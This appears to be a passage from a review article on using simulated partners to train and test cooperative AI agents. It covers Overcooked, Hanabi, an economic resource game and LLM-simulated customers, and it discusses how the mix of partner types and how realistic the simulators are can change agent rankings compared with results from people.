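PopGen has the highest average in every game, but only in the hunting game is the gap larger than the two standard deviations combined. No people took part. The test partners were programs that researchers had written by hand, four for each game, and each followed one simple rule. In Overcooked, the result depended heavily on which of these partners the agent met:

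| Scripted partner | PopGen agent | CoMeDi agent |
|---|---|---|
| Only loads onions | 36 | 11 |
| Loads onions and starts the pot, but never serves | 341 | 81 |
| Only fetches a dish and serves | 53 | 141 |
| Waits at the pot, then serves | 53 | 112 |

PopGen's lead comes almost entirely from the second partner. If that kind of partner made up less than about 14% of the group and the other three were equally common, the CoMeDi agent would have the higher average. The test weighted the four partners equally, but people may not play in these four ways equally often. A study with people could therefore reverse the ranking even if every simulated score were correct.

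Teiletche and colleagues also varied the number of distinct behaviors while keeping the number of partners at eight. With one or two behaviors, every trained agent failed completely with at least one scripted partner. With three or more, the average score with the worst partner rose to as much as 39. The average score over all partners improved little after four behaviors. This supports the idea that an agent copes better once it has trained with partners that cover each of the main jobs. Starting partners from different random points doesn't guarantee that coverage. In the landmark game, populations of four self-play partners used an average of only 2.8 of the four equally good meeting places.

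### An economic game with real stakes

The cooks in Overcooked have no conflict of interest, so these results may not carry over to games with free riders. Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, trained an agent for a game with such a conflict. The agent controls a pool of up to 200 units and in each round divides some or all of it among four players. Each player chooses how much of their share to keep as earnings and returns the rest, which grows by 40% before it goes back into the pool. A player earns more in a round by keeping everything, but the pool runs out if everyone does so. The agent aims to maximize the players' total earnings over 40 rounds.

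The researchers recorded 537 games in which people played under a range of allocation rules. They then trained a neural network to predict a player's next choice from the offers, the previous returns, the size of the pool and the network's memory of the game. Four versions of this network served as virtual players, and the agent learned by allocating resources to them.

Koster and colleagues tested the agent on new people, with 40 groups playing under the agent and 40 under each of three fixed rules. One rule split the pool equally, another gave each player a share proportional to what they had just returned, and the third mixed the two. Players earned about 150% more under the agent than under the proportional rule, which was the best of the three, and their earnings were less unequal. All four players were still receiving resources at the end in about 36% of the agent's games, compared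 with 30% under the mixed rule, 5% under equal division and none under the proportional rule.

The virtual players matched people well at the level of whole games, with similar distributions of total earnings, inequality, number of active players and the round in which the pool ran out. In a harder test, the researchers designed a new rule that shared more equally when the pool was nearly full. The simulations correctly predicted that this rule would do about as well as the agent, even though the virtual players had not been trained on any games played under it.

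None of this shows that the virtual players had the right mix of types, because different mixes can produce the same group totals. The software also reduced variety by always taking the range of amounts that the network rated most probable for each choice, then drawing an amount within it. Behavior that only a minority would show in a given situation could disappear. The four virtual players were snapshots of one network at different stages of training. The researchers selected them by how much the groups earned in simulations, not by how well they represented different kinds of people. The players could still behave differently within a game, because each responded to its own history.

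The agent worked with people despite these shortcuts. When players returned nothing, it learned to withhold resources from them, usually for one to five rounds, and then make them a generous offer. For that policy to succeed, the virtual players probably had to respond to exclusion and readmission roughly as people do. That similarity may matter more here than the exact share of free riders.

Koster and colleagues later trained new virtual players on 990 games and used them to train a second agent. The second agent earned more for people than the new rule did, while the first had only matched it. Better virtual players could explain the improvement, but the researchers also used eight of them instead of four and changed the size of the agent's memory. They also tested twice as many groups, which makes a small advantage easier to detect.

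### Is breadth enough?

A short calculation suggests when the shares of each type should matter. Suppose 5% of people are defectors, who defect 90% of the time, and the rest are cooperators, who defect 10% of the time. An agent trains with equal numbers of each type, so training rewards it for acting as if half of all partners were defectors. The table gives the probability that a partner is a defector under the training shares and the human shares.

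| What the agent has seen | With training shares | With human shares |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 5% |
| One defection | 90% | 32% |
| Two defections | 99% | 81% |

The wrong shares would badly mislead the agent on its first move and after one defection, but after a second defection it would infer from either set of shares that its partner is probably a defector. If the training population had contained no defectors, further evidence would help less, because the agent would never have practiced responding to one. The effect of wrong shares should therefore fade over a long interaction, though the effect of leaving out a type entirely can last. Training with extra defectors even has an advantage, since an agent that meets them in only one game in twenty learns about them slowly.

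By this reasoning, training with a broad range of partners suits Overcooked. An agent observes its partner's movements hundreds of times in a one-minute game, so it loses only a few seconds if its first guess is wrong. A single-round negotiation gives it no chance to correct a wrong guess, so getting the share of each partner type right should matter much more, as it did for the three-type populations compared earlier.

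The studies with people are consistent with this view but can't confirm it, because other things besides partner variety also improve an agent. *Adaptive Human–AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* (Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo, 2026) trained two agents of different designs with the same 16 partners. In tests with 24 people, the new design scored 30% to 75% more than the older one, depending on the kitchen. Those gains are as large as many that other papers attribute to better partners. If a comparison changes both the agent's design and its partners, we can therefore learn little from it about the effect of either.

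Varying the surroundings can also help. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang and Liang, November 2026) cites earlier work in which an agent trained by self-play in many kitchens coped better with both new people and new kitchens. The paper's own method varies partners and kitchens together, and it did best among the methods compared. An agent that has practiced in many kitchens may rely less on any one routine, whoever its partner is.

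*Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control*, an October 2026 paper, begins a more direct test of human likeness by giving simulated partners the perceptual and motor limits of real people. These partners behave in broadly the same ways as real players but vary less among themselves. Agents trained with them match the strongest alternatives when playing with other simulated partners, but the planned study with people has not yet taken place. If the agents do well in it, that will suggest that realistic individual behavior can make up for some missing variety.

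### An experiment on the shares alone

None of these studies varied the shares of partner types while holding everything else fixed. PopGen's test with eight partners came closest, but it changed which behaviors were present as well as how common each was. To separate the two, researchers could build one set of simulated partners from human data and train identical agents on different mixtures of them:

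| Training population | Types present | Shares |
|---|---|---|
| Human mix | All | As in people |
| Equal mix | All | The same for every type |
| Shuffled mix | All | Human shares, assigned to the wrong types |
| Missing type | All but the rarest | Otherwise as in people |
| No lasting types | None | Everyone acts at the average human rates |

The first three populations have the same coverage and differ only in fidelity. Comparing the human mix with the fourth population would show how much a missing type hurts the agent's performance, and comparing it with the fifth would show how much lasting differences help. The agent's design, the number of training games and the partners' policies would be the same for every population. Each population would need several training runs, because the standard deviations in the PopGen results show how much agents can vary between runs.

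People should play both a single-round and a repeated version of a game in which their interests conflict with the agent's, such as a prisoner's dilemma or a public goods game. If the calculation above is right, the human mix will clearly beat the equal and shuffled mixes in the single-round version, and the three will be close in the repeated one. If the human mix also clearly wins in the repeated version, training with a broad range of partners isn't enough on its own.

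Such a study needs more people than the Overcooked experiments had. In the ten-round stag hunt, when 5% of people always defect, an agent that always cooperates earns only 1.35 points less on average than one that copies its partner's last move. Detecting that difference four times out of five would take roughly 360 people per agent. Researchers could use fewer if they first had people play against scripted partners to identify their types, then invited back extra members of the rare types and weighted the scores by each type's real share.

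## Simulated partners as a test of AI agents

A simulated population that trains good agents may still be poor for testing them. In training, difficult partners can appear as often as is useful, but test results have to agree with results from people. Agents should rank in the same order with simulated partners as with people and fail in the same situations. If the developer wants to know whether an agent is good enough to release, and not just which of two agents is better, the scores also need to be close to those agents get with people.

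### Partners that each call for a different response

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ZSC-Eval*, built a test for cooperative games without using human data. To create candidate partners, they gave each one its own reward function:

partner's reward = game reward + Σⱼ *w*ⱼ × (number of times event *j* happens)

In Overcooked, delivering a soup is one event, and a partner that loses 20 points for each delivery learns to leave the serving to someone else. At most three events carry a weight, and the game reward stays in the formula to discourage sabotage. Each candidate learns alongside a second agent that receives only the game reward and so learns a near-best response to that candidate.

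The next step reduces up to 194 candidates to a few dozen or fewer. Wang, Zhang and colleagues describe each best response by how often it triggers each event, and they look for the set of partners whose best responses overlap least. For two best responses with event counts *a* and *b*, the measure is

|*a*|² |*b*|² − (*a* · *b*)²

Suppose one best response loads ten onions and delivers no soups. If a second loads five onions and also delivers no soups, the pair scores 100 × 25 − 50² = 0. If the second instead loads no onions and delivers five soups, the pair scores 100 × 25 − 0 = 2,500. The researchers then add less-trained versions of the chosen partners to vary skill levels.

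An agent's result with each partner is its score divided by the score of the best response to that partner. An agent that earns 60 where 80 was possible gets 0.75. This makes results with strong and weak partners comparable. By this measure, existing agents fell further short of the best possible result with skilled partners than with moderately skilled ones. However, the overall score averages only the middle half of the results, so an agent could fail completely with nearly a quarter of the partners without lowering its overall score.

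The method chooses partners that call for different best responses, regardless of how many people play like each one. In a repeated stag hunt, the best reply to both an always-cooperator and a tit-for-tat player is to cooperate, so the method would treat the two as near-duplicates. In a long prisoner's dilemma, they call for opposite replies, so the method would include both. The selected partners can reveal what an agent can't do, but its average score with them doesn't predict how well it will do with people.

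### Two human experiments that disagree

Wang, Zhang and colleagues compared their rankings with those from 145 people, each of whom played one-minute games with seven agents in two kitchens. The table gives the rank correlation with the human results for five of the agents, where 1 means the same order.

| Simulated partners | Coordination Ring | Counter Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| ZSC-Eval | 0.90 | 1.00 |
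| Imitation of human play | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Agents trained by self-play | 0.70 | 0.10 |

The self-play agent came last with every set of partners, so the sets differ only in how they rank the other four agents. ZSC-Eval did better than imitation in only one kitchen. It may also favor HSP, an agent trained with partners built in much the same way as the test partners.

A second experiment casts doubt on the human ranking itself. Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2026), in *Who is Helping Whom?*, recruited 36 students, five of them for a pilot, to play with agents trained by the same four methods. FCP is the method of Strouse and colleagues, MEP rewards training partners for acting differently, and COLE keeps adding partners during training. These are the results for Counter Circuit:

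| Agent | Rank with people in the ZSC-Eval study | Average score with people in the later study | Average score with an imitation of people in the later study |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSP | 1 | 41 | 160 |
| FCP | 2 | 23 | 100 |
| MEP | 3 | 50 | 140 |
| COLE | 4 | 76 | 100 |

The rank correlation between the two human experiments is −0.8. The later experiment was much smaller, and the agents or game settings may have differed, so this doesn't prove that the two groups of people would rank the agents in opposite orders. But a simulated population that agreed perfectly with one experiment would have been badly wrong about the other. Before relying on a simulated population's rank correlation with people, a developer needs to know how well one group of people predicts another.

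The agent rankings produced with the imitation in the later study were also misleading. HSP ranked first with the imitation but only third with real players, while COLE rose from joint last to first.

### What a team score leaves out

Biswas and colleagues also asked whether a high score means the agent cooperated. They counted how often one player's action made the other's possible, such as when one put an onion on the counter and the other picked it up. They considered an exchange constructive only if it contributed to the goal and the players didn't hand the item back.

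In a kitchen where neither player could make soup alone, the number of constructive exchanges correlated at 0.81 with the team's reward. The correlation was 0.19 in Counter Circuit, where one player can do everything. People in Counter Circuit often did something the agent could have built on, but the agents failed to do so 70% to 98% of the time, compared with 37% to 41% in the other kitchen.

Some of the openings may not have been invitations, since a player might put down an onion just to free their hands. Ignoring an opening can also be efficient if the agent has something better to do. Even so, a good score in Counter Circuit may mean the person worked around the agent. Much of the evidence that varied training partners help comes from team scores in that kitchen, which are better evidence of how much soup the teams delivered than of whether the agents adapted to people.

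### Can a few proxies stand in for many players?

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own and depend on a limited number of hints. A perfect game scores 25, and a third mistake reduces the score to zero. A hint helps only if both players interpret it the same way, so an agent has to know its partner's conventions.

Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, trained four simulated players, or proxies, on more than 147,000 games from an online community, two for two-player games and two for three-player games. Each proxy started as a clone of the recorded players. The clones failed in unfamiliar positions and, when paired with copies of themselves, scored zero in 11% to 18% of two-player games and 66% to 76% of three-player games.

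The researchers therefore continued the training with self-play, while penalizing each proxy for moving away from its clone. Training makes this quantity as small as possible:

(1 − λ) × self-play loss + λ × KL(clone ‖ proxy)

If λ were 0, the proxy would be trained only to win and could develop conventions that no person uses. It would remain a clone if λ were 1. The finished proxies scored zero in fewer than 0.4% of games.

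Dizdarević and colleagues checked in several ways that the proxies still played like people. The proxies coordinated well with the clones in most games, except those where a clone broke down. In two-player games kept out of the training data, a proxy's first choice matched the person's move 63% of the time, 3 to 8 percentage points less often than its clone's. The proxies also gave hints about as often as people did. In the two-player game, they hinted on 45% to 48% of the turns when a hint was available, compared with 47% for people.

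These checks support the claim that the proxies play like a typical member of the community, but they compare averages, so they can't show that the proxies capture the variety among players. The two proxies for each version of the game also work well together, which suggests that they play alike. The recorded players all followed one family of conventions, and none of the 3,079 released games scored below 13, so the proxies are probably a poor guide to beginners. A proxy responds to the course of a game and may adjust to an unusual partner, but that doesn't mean it represents several kinds of partner.

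The challenge keeps the proxies on a server, and developers must register in advance to play 1,000 games with them, which makes it harder to tune an agent to the test. In the first two-player results, the best agent averaged 21.0 points without learning from any human games. An agent trained with a clone of the small released sample averaged 19.4, and the method of Strouse and colleagues averaged 14.0. DeepSeek-R1, a language model from early 2025, averaged 9.9 over 100 games, even though its prompt described the conventions. Nobody yet knows whether these agents would rank in the same order with human partners, because Dizdarević and colleagues leave games between people and the proxies to future work.

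In an earlier experiment with real players, reported in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022), two AI agents outscored human experts overall when each played with a range of unfamiliar people. The agents tended to do better than the experts with non-expert partners, but the experts had a clear lead when they played with other experts. The groups were small and the standard errors large. If the pattern is real, though, who plays better depends on the partner's skill, and a test with two similar simulated partners could not show this.

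### When interests conflict

Overcooked and Hanabi reward both players equally. In the 2024 Concordia contest, language-model agents instead faced situations where interests partly conflict, from negotiations to collective action problems. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes the contest, which took place in a text-based simulation. Agents met a variety of partners in unfamiliar situations, and their results depended on whether they found and used opportunities for mutual gain. They fell well short of cooperating reliably, particularly when they had to persuade others or enforce a norm.

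Variety among simulated partners only makes it less likely that an agent succeeds by luck with one kind of partner. A good result in the contest would predict success with people only if the simulated partners responded to persuasion and punishment roughly as people do.

### Language models as customers

Tests of customer-service agents face the same problem. In τ-bench, a widely used test, a language model plays a customer who wants to change a flight or return a purchase, and software checks whether the agent left the database in the right state. Two 2026 studies replaced the simulated customers with people.

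Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customers in 165 tasks with a GPT-5.2 agent. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It succeeded more often, up to 77.8% of the time, when most general-purpose language models played the customers. The simulated customers were more polite than people and gave more information at once. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 29% of people's.

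The 31 simulators included GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and stronger models have appeared since. Among the GPT models, the more capable ones generally behaved more like people, but this didn't reliably hold for other model families. Telling GPT-5 mini to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration corrected some habits but exaggerated others, and its overall likeness to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

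Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that tests with simulated customers understated an agent's success on some tasks and overstated it on others. They chose 18 retail tasks spread evenly over six levels of difficulty, from tasks that a GPT-4o agent never completed in five attempts with a simulated customer to tasks it always completed, so its average success rate in simulation was 50%. With people in the United States, the average was 45.2%, but the gap was much larger at some levels of difficulty. The agent succeeded 31% of the time on tasks with a simulated rate of zero, and only 39% of the time on those with a simulated rate of 60%.

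The error on the hardest tasks may be partly an artifact, because the researchers used the same five attempts to sort the tasks and to measure simulated success. A task with a true success rate of 31% would produce five failures in a row about one time in six. Such chance failures are less likely to explain the gap at 60%, although that level contained only three tasks.

The error also varied with the customers' dialect. The agent succeeded on 50.6% of tasks for speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The typical gap between simulated and real success rates was 12 percentage points for the first group and 20 for the second, so subtracting a fixed amount from every simulated score would not correct the results.

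The agent also failed for different reasons with simulated customers than with people. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations of each kind and blamed the agent alone for 49% of the failures with simulated customers, but only 24% of those with people. With people, the customer usually caused the failure, for example by misunderstanding something. A developer who studied only the simulated failures would improve the agent's execution and neglect its handling of confused customers. More detailed customer descriptions may help. In one case from *CUEing User Simulators* (2026), GPT-5.4 mini played a customer from a description of a real one, and a GPT-5.2 agent made the same wrong exchange as it had with the real customer. When the simulator didn't have the description, the agent made the right exchange.

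*Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) cites work in which more realistic simulated users substantially lowered an assistant's apparent performance. But a lower score doesn't by itself show that the simulated users are realistic. In the study by Zhou, Sun and colleagues, four models specially trained to simulate people or users all produced lower success rates than human users did, probably because the models couldn't follow the complicated instructions.

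The automatic check marked some conversations as failures, but people considered 71% of these successful. They couldn't see the database, so some were presumably wrong, but a developer who matched simulated and human scores on this check could still misjudge how satisfied people would be.

### The right order at the wrong level

Each of these customer-service studies tested only one agent with people, so neither can show whether simulated customers rank agents correctly. Evidence from conversational search suggests that they might, even when the scores are too high.

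In *AutoSim*, Zerhoudi, Mitrovic and Granitzer (2026) had a simulated user rank 12 search systems and compared its rankings with those based on human relevance judgments. Over three annual datasets, the rank correlations (Kendall's τ) were 0.66, 0.91 and 0.91. Without ties, a correlation of 0.66 means that the two rankings put 83% of pairs of systems in the same order. But the systems differed widely in quality, and among the six closest in quality in the first dataset, the correlation fell to 0.33, which is consistent with chance.

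The same kind of simulator overstated how well search worked. When real users' queries found little, the simulated user's queries scored 0.136 higher on a scale from 0 to 1 and found a relevant passage on 57% of the turns where real users found none. Asking for shorter messages reduced the error to 0.087. Only fine-tuning on real users' messages brought it to 0.014, too small to distinguish from zero.

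The two results come from different parts of the simulator. One part judged whether passages were relevant, and its rankings were nearly the same with or without a persona. Another part wrote the queries and needed to behave like a person, so a correct ranking is not evidence that simulated users act like real ones.

A simulator that behaves more like people does not necessarily rank agents better. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) compared six simulators on 351 real work sessions in November 2026. The simulator that best reproduced real users' behavior was not the one whose rankings agreed best with their reactions.

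They also planted ten faults in simulated users running on GPT-5.6 Terra, such as approving broken work or favoring one agent. Three existing sets of measures each missed four or five of the faults, and all three missed the favoritism, which directly distorts a ranking. The researchers' own measures detected all ten, but the researchers had also designed the faults. One fault, quitting too early, made the simulation look more realistic because the normal simulated users had longer sessions than people did.

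### How the mix of partners can reverse a ranking

As with PopGen's scripted partners, the wrong shares of partner types can put the wrong agent first even when every simulated score is correct. For example, two agents might each play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma described at the start with simulated partners. In each round, both players score 3 if they cooperate and 2 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector scores 4 and the cooperator scores 0. One agent always defects and the other plays tit-for-tat. Each partner always cooperates, always defects, or reciprocates by playing tit-for-tat.

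| Partner type | Share in the test | Share among people | Always-defect agent earns | Tit-for-tat agent earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 1/3 | 15% | 40 | 30 |
| Reciprocates | 1/3 | 80% | 22 | 30 |
| Always defects | 1/3 | 5% | 20 | 18 |
| **Average in the test** | | | **27.3** | **26.0** |
| **Average with people** | | | **24.6** | **29.4** |

The human shares roughly match Anwar and Georgalos's estimates for people who played and chatted with one another, if every strategy that responds to a defection counts as reciprocating. The test favors the always-defect agent, but the tit-for-tat agent would earn almost five points more per game with people. Dividing each score by the best achievable score, as in ZSC-Eval, wouldn't prevent the error, because with equal shares the always-defect agent would still lead by 0.90 to 0.87.

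The developer can correct the ranking without playing another game if the report lists each agent's score with each type of partner, but not if it lists only the two averages. If always-cooperators remain three times as common as always-defectors, the tit-for-tat agent scores higher whenever more than half of the partners reciprocate. Someone who expects a different mix of partners can apply other shares to the same scores.

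Separate results for each type also reveal failures with rare types that an average would hide. Simulation makes these failures easier to measure, because a developer can run as many games with a rare type as with a common one, then weight the results by each type's share of the human population. Each type's score still needs to be checked with some real people. Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend comparing agents broadly in simulation, then having people complete a smaller set of tasks that covers every domain and includes both easy and hard cases. If the developer selects those people by type, they can use the same games to check which simulated scores to trust.
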